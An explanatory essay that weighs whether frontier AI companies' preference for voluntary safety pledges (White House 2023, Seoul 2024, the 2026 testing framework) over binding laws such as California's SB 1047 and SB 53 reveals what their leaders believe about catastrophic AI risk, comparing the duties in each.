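# Why AI Companies Preferred Voluntary Safety Pledges to Binding Law, and What This Shows About Their Beliefs

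## What is the argument from voluntary pledges to private belief?

At the White House in 2023, and again for a summit in Seoul in 2024, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems promised governments that they would test those systems for dangers and take precautions before releasing them. Most of these companies then resisted bills that would have turned similar promises into law. Several of their chief executives had already warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Some observers conclude from this that the executives do not believe their own warnings.

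The companies are the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which Dario Amodei runs. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Elon Musk runs xAI.

A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise that carries no penalty of its own if the company breaks it. A statutory duty is an obligation in legislation that a regulator, prosecutor or court can enforce. A restaurant that puts a card in its window promising a clean kitchen has made a pledge. The hygiene code imposes a statutory duty, and an inspector can shut the restaurant down for breaching it, even if the card and the code use the same words. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study that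 scored the companies on their 2023 promises, warns that a pledge can create an "illusion" of significant action while the company changes nothing.

The argument also borrows from economics the idea of a revealed preference, a ranking of options that an observer infers from what someone chooses rather than what they say. A shopper who praises brown bread but buys white every week at the same price has a revealed preference for white. A revealed belief is someone's estimate of how likely something is, also inferred from their choices. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella probably thinks rain is unlikely. But that inference requires an assumption about what the person wants, because someone who enjoys getting wet would leave the umbrella behind whatever the forecast.

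### The warnings

Altman gave his best-known warning to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman responded by discussing jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was also testifying, then pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman answers that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and adds that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

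Altman also proposed specific rules when Senator John Kennedy asked for them. He wanted a new agency to license work above a certain level of capability, with the power to withdraw the licence. He also wanted models to pass set tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape, and independent auditors to check the results. Altman was slightly more cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), which said the government "should consider" a combination of licensing or registration requirements.

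Two weeks later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, announced its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, as well as Microsoft's chief technology officer and two co-founders of xAI.

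Signing committed them to rather little, since the statement gives no probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people make a vast effort to stop it, also signed. He said in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* that the statement sounds true even to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control. Amodei has been more definite. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Such figures remain rare. Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that when staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google testified to the New York City Council in October 2026, they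 could not say how big the risk is.

The belief in question is that AI carries a serious chance of catastrophe. The argument can apply to these executives even if they don't think catastrophe is the most likely outcome. It hardly applies to Meta, though. Zuckerberg told an interviewer in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2024 he still thought nothing due within the next year came close to an existential risk. Both remarks appear in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay by the journalist Garrison Lovely. A company whose chief plays down the danger and then fights a safety law may be wrong, but it isn't contradicting itself.

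### The argument in premises

The bill that critics usually have in mind is California's SB 1047 of 2024, which would have required developers of the very largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. With that bill as the example, the argument runs:

1. The law asked for the same safety measures that the companies had already promised.
2. The only thing the law added was enforcement.
3. A leader who saw a serious chance of catastrophe would want those measures enforced.
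4. The companies did not want them enforced.
5. So their leaders do not see a serious chance of catastrophe, or do not care enough about it.

Premises 3 and 4 together imply that the companies are not afraid, because fear would make them want enforcement and they do not want it. Without premises 1 and 2, a company could reply that it disliked something else in the bill, perhaps a vague definition, and had no objection to being held to its word.

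Each premise needs different evidence. Anyone can check premise 1 by comparing the duties in the pledges with those in the bill. Checking premise 2 also requires reading the rest of the bill, including who enforces it, at which level of government, and with what liability. Premise 2 could well be false even if the duties match, because a statute rarely adds only a penalty.

Premise 4 concerns conduct, so letters, testimony and lobbying records bear on it, but they do not show a single industry position. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that Google and Meta publicly opposed SB 1047, a Microsoft lobbyist said the company was neutral, and Anthropic offered support if legislators made extensive changes. Positions have since shifted. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all called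 in writing for regulation of frontier models. Yet the agreement President Trump signed that September was again voluntary, and *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) says it largely lets the companies police themselves.

Premise 3 is much harder to check than the others, because it concerns what a person would want if he held a certain belief, and whether he holds it is what's in dispute. Economic theory and the behaviour of frightened people in other industries can help, as can anything the person has said about how his fear relates to the policy he supports. Altman gave unusually good evidence of this last kind in 2023, when Senator Lindsey Graham asked him why he was so willing to have an agency. He answered that OpenAI had been clear about the technology's upsides and downsides, and "that's why we think we need an agency". He also agreed when Graham went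 on to suggest that the agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking away its licence.

Altman more or less asserted premise 3 about himself, so his critics do not have to guess at it. He was speaking of a federal agency, and OpenAI's stated ground for opposing SB 1047 a year later was that regulation belonged at the federal level, so the two positions are just about consistent. They are harder to reconcile with his return to the Senate in May 2025, when, Fortune (2025) reported, he stressed to federal legislators that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down.

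### Who has argued this way

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, came close to stating premise 1 outright when he said that the bill asked large laboratories "to do what they've already committed to doing". He was replying to a letter of 21 August 2024 in which OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill. His reply, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), came out the same day and observed that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. Wiener took this as an admission that the core duties, to evaluate very powerful models before release and to be able to shut them down, were "reasonable and implementable". He also noted that OpenAI had repeatedly committed itself to such evaluations. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but it had not done so and he doubted that it would. He answered the claim that companies would leave California by pointing out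 that the bill covered anyone doing business there, wherever they had their headquarters.

OpenAI's silence about the bill's clauses is weaker evidence than Wiener claimed, because a company that thinks a state is the wrong body to legislate has no need to go through the bill line by line. OpenAI's own record of promises is better evidence, and Wiener had that too. His argument also depended on the bill being cheap to obey, because a costly law gives even a worried company a reason to resist. He called the bill a "light touch" measure in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from his office.

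The day after Wiener's reply, former OpenAI employees William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of California's legislature. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they explained that they had resigned because they lost trust that the company would develop its systems safely and honestly. They wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, had "already largely agreed" to the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul. The main difference, in their view, was that the bill would force developers to show the public that they were keeping these commitments, and would hold them accountable if they were not.

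These two sentences state premises 1 and 2, hedged with "largely" in the first and "main" in the second. They also divide enforcement into proof that a company is keeping its promise and consequences if it isn't, and one can exist without the other. In 2026, Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois asked the companies for an externally verified pact on the pace of development, as his office announced in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. A developer that refused independent checks even when they carried no penalty would be harder to excuse than one that feared lawsuits.

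Saunders and Kokotajlo drew a narrower conclusion from OpenAI's opposition than the one in step 5. They wrote that the company's complaints "don't seem in good faith" and that its stance raised questions about "the strength of those commitments". To show that the company had not earned confidence, they alleged that it had released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures, and that it had threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity, in some cases worth millions of dollars, unless they gave up the right to criticise it. They cited Altman as one of the leaders in the field who agree about the danger, quoting his remark that the worst case could be "lights out for all of us", and did not suggest that he thinks AI is safe. They doubted his reliability, and their letter is more persuasive if his fear is real.

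Others have inferred belief from conduct. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company in 2023 that the public would know the extinction statement "isn't just theater" when its signatories quit their jobs and unplugged the data centres. Her test is much harder to meet than SB 1047, because she wanted the executives to stop building AI, while the bill would have let them continue with precautions. An executive could believe the statement and still fail her test because he thinks, as Musk has indicated he does, that the race would go on without him. That would not obviously excuse rejecting rules that would have bound his rivals too.

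### Three conclusions that people run together

Under step 5, the leaders may think catastrophe improbable, or they may think it fairly probable but not care enough to make the sacrifices needed to prevent it. In ordinary debate, people often add the charge that the leaders never meant their warnings. Neither possibility in step 5 shows this. The walker without an umbrella may expect sunshine or may not care about rain, but he could still have been sincere when he told a neighbour last week that it would pour.

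Someone who thinks the risk is low may still have given honest warnings earlier, because people change their minds. Altman said in an interview in late 2023, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In an essay in Obsolete, Lovely allows that such shifts may reflect a real change of view as AI developed, but gives more weight to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. Either way, opposition to a bill in August 2024 is poor evidence of what Altman believed in May 2023.

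Low concern is a stranger position, but the same essay gives a possible example. Several sources report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, thinks AI could kill everyone and has dismissed efforts to prevent it as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". If the reports are accurate, someone like Page could oppose every safety law while rating the risk as high as any campaigner does, and it would be a mistake to infer from this opposition that he thought the risk was low.

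A charge of insincerity needs separate evidence and should specify which stated belief was insincere. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) asked whether Altman had "actually" meant any of what he told the Senate, and concluded that he probably should not have believed Altman. His evidence includes OpenAI's lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act while Altman was telling Congress that he favoured regulation. This is a fair reason to doubt that Altman wanted to be regulated, but not that he thought AI was dangerous. Marcus also cited Altman's warning of "significant harm to the world" as a reason for the government to trust Altman less.

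There is fairly good evidence that company leaders sincerely believe in the danger itself. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI was founded and long before it had a product to promote. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) makes the same point about company leaders generally, and adds that the worry is common among people with nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or higher. The survey cannot show what any chief executive thinks, but it suggests that the fear is ordinary in the field. Karpf (2026), a hostile critic, accepts in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the insiders believe what they are saying, but holds that nobody else is obliged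 to believe them.

Step 5 leaves out another explanation. In testimony on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of Parliament that the chief executives are a few years from building something that scares them. He said they would like someone to step in and defuse the race but generally do not believe anyone can. A leader who thinks this way might see little point in a law that slowed his own company but did not stop the race. He could oppose it even if he thought the danger was high, cared about it a good deal and had meant every warning, so premise 3 would be false in his case.

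## What did the companies promise, and on what terms?

Whether the safety bills contained any new requirements depends on what the companies had already promised. Between 2023 and 2026 the frontier developers signed two sets of written commitments and several agreements to let governments test their models, and in June 2026 President Trump invited them to join a further testing scheme. A few of the duties are specific enough that an outsider could catch a company breaking them, while others are so vague that it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

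### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024. Musk's xAI did not join in any of these rounds.

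The full wording is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In shortened form, the companies promised to:

1. Red-team their models before major releases, which means having their own staff and outside experts attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The tests were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias.
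2. "Work toward" sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments, through a forum that they would set up or join.
3. Guard the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model.
4. Offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks, or other ways for users to tell that AI made a sound or an image.
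6. Publish a report on every significant new model, covering its limitations, its safety evaluations and its effects on society.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

The last of these is roughly what the companies were already in business to do. The promises to test and to report matter most for a comparison with the safety bills. The list of things to test for is fairly specific and includes self-copying, which Altman had raised in the Senate two months earlier. But Altman had wanted tests that a model must pass, and the White House text doesn't set a standard for passing. A company could find that its model gave real help to someone building a weapon, report the finding, release the model anyway and still claim to have kept all eight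 commitments.

Much of the rest is vague. The companies did not agree on a common set of tests or on how detailed their reports should be, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The watermarking promise covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed a watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score the companies, because the original wording gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough. It also found that some promises hardly applied to some signatories, since several of them largely do not develop models and so had few weights to guard.

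Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to ones "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. On the day of signing, these promises therefore covered no model that anyone could use. It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each later release. If it meant July 2023, the promises soon covered every serious new model. If it meant the date of each release, a company could release a model slightly weaker than its rival's best without the promises applying to it. For the September signatories, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best. This covered new models from companies well behind the leaders, which might otherwise never have had a model in scope.

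The commitments took effect at once and set no deadlines, and nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them. An Associated Press report published by Fortune (2023) noted the same day that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The commitments did carry one indirect risk under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and it has previously treated a company's failure to keep certain public promises as deception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), another law firm's note, warned that a company breaking these commitments could expose itself in the same way.

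The commitments include no procedure for leaving. The companies said they "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but they did not say whether a state or foreign law would count. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments.

That clause makes it hard to treat the pledge as a substitute for law, because the companies signed a text under which law was expected to replace the pledge. The White House was blunter in its introduction, which describes the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". In September it called them a "bridge to government action". The clause did not oblige the companies to support any particular bill or to help bring regulation about, but they knew from it that binding rules on the same subjects were expected.

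### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 go further because they include a promise to stop. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, as an international summit opened in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies, including all the main American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and, this time, xAI. The others were Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese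 companies MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to twenty.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework, its policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The deadline was the next summit, which France held in February 2025. This is the only pledge with a date on which an outsider could check whether a document had been published. The four newcomers appeared on the list only days before the summit.

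AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a full copy of the text in an AI policy database, sets out what the framework must contain. The company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it arrived at them, and give specific examples. It must also describe the precautions that would keep risk below the thresholds and say what it will do if a model reaches one. In the strongest sentence in any of the pledges, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no precautions can keep the risk below the threshold.

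Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to give a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen. It tests a new model and finds that it gives such help. The company trains the model to refuse, screens users, and estimates how much risk is left. If it thinks that risk is below its threshold, it may release the model. If it can't get the risk below the threshold, it has promised not to release the model and, where necessary, to stop developing it.

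The weakness is that each company both sets its own risk thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them. A developer proceeds "only if they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough. It should take advice from "trusted actors" when it sets its thresholds, including its home government "as appropriate", and outside evaluators may take part in testing, again "as appropriate". The text requires thresholds specific enough for somebody to tell whether a company has crossed them, but it gives outsiders no right to inspect the company's models or test results.

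The companies promised to be open about how they were carrying out these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They would share more with their governments in private. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their risks and compliance, which a company could do by saying that none of them take part.

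The Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that trails the leaders may have no models that qualify. That limit matters less than it did in the White House text, because companies promised to publish a framework whether or not they had such a model ready. The Seoul text also repeats the eight White House commitments almost item by item, as "current best practices" that the signatories affirm. xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments in 2023, took them on this way in 2024.

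The signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided that they announced the change and gave reasons. How much they could change depends on how one reads the text, which separates three broad outcomes from the detailed approaches to meeting them. The relevant outcome is only that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", and the promise not to deploy is one of the detailed approaches. On a literal reading, a company could raise its thresholds, or perhaps even drop that promise, and remain a signatory in good standing as long as it published an explanation.

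The clause had a decent reason behind it, since testing for dangerous capabilities was a young science in 2024 and permanent thresholds set that spring would probably have become outdated. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, said in the British announcement that the company was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on refining approaches as the science developed. But a company is most likely to want a different threshold when the old one is about to delay a product, and the text offers no way to tell whether a change was made for scientific or commercial reasons, beyond the company's own account.

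Several people who welcomed the commitments expected law to follow. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was speaking as an adviser to xAI, said they help lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who led an international scientific report on AI safety, thought it obvious that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. IBM's chief privacy officer spoke in favour of "effective regulation". OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic praised the commitments in their statements but did not mention legislation there.

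### Letting governments test the models

The companies had meanwhile begun to let governments test their models, though their early commitments were weaker than they appeared in headlines. At Bletchley Park in England on 2 November 2023, ten companies and AI laboratories joined governments in a statement on safety testing. They were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* reported that companies had agreed to let the British government test their latest models, under a deal that was not legally binding. The UK government (2023) presented it as a move away from leaving judgements about safety "solely with the companies".

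In the UK government's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests of the next generation of models, before and after release, and shared an "ambition" to put this into practice, but no company promised to hand over a model. Most of the plans in the statement are the governments' own. The British government had just launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and wanted it ready to assess models due for release in 2024, but the institute still needed the companies to cooperate on each model.

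OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to more definite terms on 29 August 2024, when each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute's American counterpart. NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute, described the terms in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The government would receive access to major new models before and after their public release, and the American institute would work with the British one and suggest safety improvements to the companies. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The announcement does not mention a minimum time for the tests or any result that would delay a release.

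OpenAI signed its memorandum eight days after sending its letter opposing SB 1047. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed the agreements in the context of the growing push to regulate catastrophic risk, with the California bill as its example. SpaceDaily's *OpenAI and Anthropic to share AI models with US government* (2024), an AFP report, added that technology companies had been pressing for a voluntary approach to government oversight. Working with a federal body fitted OpenAI's view that safety rules were a federal matter, but this body had no power to make rules. Anthropic signed the same kind of memorandum on the same day, though it was by then willing to support the bill if legislators changed it enough, so signing the memorandum alone is weak evidence of a company's view of the law.

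Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements with the American institute on 5 May 2026, some twenty months after OpenAI and Anthropic. By then the Trump administration had turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta still had no agreement in late June. Hale (2026), in *We hope to sign the agreement soon*, reported that the White House was pressing the company to submit its models as OpenAI, Google and others did.

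By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that had not been released. Developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what a model was able to do, including things it would normally refuse. Some of the testing could take place in classified settings, with staff from across the government. The White House and Seoul texts did not require companies to go this far. The count comes from CAISI, which has every reason to present its work as a success and did not disclose in its announcement how often companies changed a model in response. Even so, this is the best evidence that the voluntary system gave outsiders meaningful access, because a company that wanted only to appear safe had little reason to give government experts a model without its safeguards.

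### The June 2026 order and the secret framework

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon called an urgent meeting about it with the heads of Wall Street firms, and the administration began to plan an order on advanced models. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May at a ceremony with technology executives, but he cancelled, saying he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of" America's lead over China (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). He signed the revised order on 2 June without a ceremony.

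*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model it was developing was a "covered frontier model", and could then give the government access to it for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, would decide which models were covered, using a classified set of tests.

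The 30 days is a maximum, so unless the framework adds a minimum, a developer could comply by giving the government a model on Monday and its partners the same model on Tuesday. But the order gives the government earlier access than most press accounts suggested. The period comes before release to trusted partners, which can be months earlier than the public release that O'Brien and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) both describe. Anthropic had been sharing Mythos with selected companies since the spring without releasing it to the public, and it added about 150 organisations on the day Trump signed.

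The scheme is also narrower than the earlier pledges, because it covers models only on the basis of their hacking ability. The White House and Seoul texts covered biological weapons, and the White House text also covered self-copying. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or any form of advance permission. OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked for licensing in 2023, called the order an important step, as did Anthropic and Google.

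BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compares the signed order with the May draft. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials had pushed for 14. Trump dropped the draft hours before the ceremony, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The signed order cut the period to 30 days. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called the cut "the AI industry's latest victory" in its effort to avoid heavier federal oversight.

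One possible reason companies fought over the length of a voluntary period is that they expected to feel obliged to take part. Three months would then have been a serious delay in a business where rivals release new models every few weeks. Sean Cooksey of BGR, once counsel to Vice President JD Vance, mentions another possible reason, the industry's general fear that a voluntary system will later become mandatory. Either way, some companies objected to the delay or to what might follow from it, and not simply to enforcement. That complicates the attempt to infer companies' beliefs from their pledges, which assumes that enforcement was what they disliked. The objection was probably not universal, though. BGR does not name the officials who wanted 14 days, and several companies had been planning to send executives to the signing of the 90-day version.

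Some critics thought the order gave the government too much power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly approved of it but called the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent". He feared that officials could "weaponize" it against a company they were fighting, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over a contract. A safety-minded executive might share that fear, and would have more reason to under a binding law than under a voluntary arrangement.

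The framework was due on 1 August 2026. In late July it was still uncertain how the review would work, which models would count as frontier models, and whether the scheme was "truly voluntary after all" (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was finished. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a set of tests that the government was inviting the companies to take, to check whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The announcement came a few weeks after AI agents broke into real companies.

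The public learned little else. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It also withheld the measures the tests would use and when companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories came from the right and the left, and included Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to keep some parts secret, but wanted the standards and basic structure published. They argued that if only the largest companies could see the framework, it might disadvantage smaller laboratories and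 entrench the big ones. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Trump and six technology executives signed a separate one-page accord before the end of the month.

Nobody outside the process could compare the August framework with a bill clause by clause, as anyone can with the 2023 and 2024 commitments. If a company cited the framework as a reason why a law was unnecessary, legislators would have to take the company's word for what it had agreed to.

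### What each side got out of signing

The agreements gave governments access to models that they had no general legal power to demand. This was most of the purpose for a body such as CAISI, which can't study the dangers of an unreleased model without the developer's help. In return, developers could learn about dangers they were poorly placed to discover themselves, because government specialists know things about weapons and hacking that few private testers do, and the agreements allowed for work in classified settings. A developer would want this knowledge if it really feared a catastrophe, but also for ordinary commercial reasons.

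The pledges also helped the companies' reputations. A White House announcement or a summit in Seoul gave them a government's public approval alongside their competitors, at little financial cost. Governments used these events for their own purposes too. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, called the Seoul agreement a "world first" and said the commitments "ensure" that leading companies will be transparent and accountable, but the voluntary text cannot ensure this.

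Influence over the tests may have mattered more to the companies than good publicity. Each developer sets its own thresholds under the Seoul text. Developers also help design the framework under the June 2026 order and choose the partners who see a model early. CAISI is officially the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. An agency with statutory powers would presumably consult the companies too, but it could overrule them. Some of this influence was hard to avoid, because in 2023 and 2024 the companies had much of the expertise in testing such models.

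Another advantage of pledges was speed. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and the White House had its commitments by 21 July. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said that the lesson of social media was "we've got to move fast", and that the administration would also push Congress for the authority to make the commitments last. Congress had still not granted that authority when Wiener answered OpenAI's letter in August 2024. Pledges could also cover companies in several countries, which a single legislature's laws cannot easily do. The Seoul text has signatories from China, the Emirates, France and South Korea, and a developer worried about a race with foreign rivals might reasonably prefer a weak promise from all of them to a strong duty on American companies alone.

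When the administration proposed a pledge in July 2023, there was no federal law the companies could have chosen instead. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had said only that he would introduce one. Because the alternative in Washington was nothing at all, the signatures are not evidence that the companies preferred a pledge to a law. Both a frightened executive and a cynical one would have signed. The companies faced a real choice between promising and being bound when legislators put similar duties into a bill.

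## What would the proposed laws have added to the pledges?

Those duties were more similar in some laws than in others. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a milder law that Wiener had also written. The amended version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and an Illinois law of July 2026 copy much of SB 53's wording. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before SB 1047 reached Newsom.

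Wiener called SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. That description fits SB 53 fairly well, but it fits perhaps half of SB 1047. The other half contains most of what a company might have disliked.

### The duties compared

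The table compares the pledges with California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's amended RAISE Act (*An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the EU's AI Act.

| Duty | Pledges | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes, by the company's own methods | Yes, with records that would let others repeat the tests | As the company's own framework provides, with results published | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Yes, including attacks on the model |
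| Publishing a safety framework | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, from 2028 | No, but a code of practice has companies give one to the regulator |
| Keeping to the framework | Promised, but the company may change it | Yes, under a named senior employee | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | The duty is to reduce the risk itself |
| Reporting incidents | "Work toward" sharing information | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | As RAISE | "Without undue delay" |
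| Outside audit | No | Every year | No | No | Every year, from 2028 | No, but the European Commission can evaluate a model |
| Protecting model weights | Yes, for unreleased models | Yes, including against well-resourced hackers | The company must describe its protections and keep to them | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Yes |
| Ability to shut models down | No | Yes | No | No | No | No, but the Commission can order a model off the market |
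| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes, including contractors | Yes, for staff who handle serious risks | No | As SB 53 | Yes, through a separate EU directive |

The laws define their scope more clearly than the pledges do. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. The three signed state laws in the table keep the 10^26 figure and place their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million a year. The EU imposes its strictest duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes at 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure. A company can work out in advance whether it meets these tests. Releasing a model slightly weaker than its rival's best wouldn't exempt the company, as it perhaps would under the White House text.

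The state laws cover fewer subjects than the pledges, though. SB 53 deals with "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. None of the state laws covers the White House promises on bias, watermarks and research into society's great challenges.

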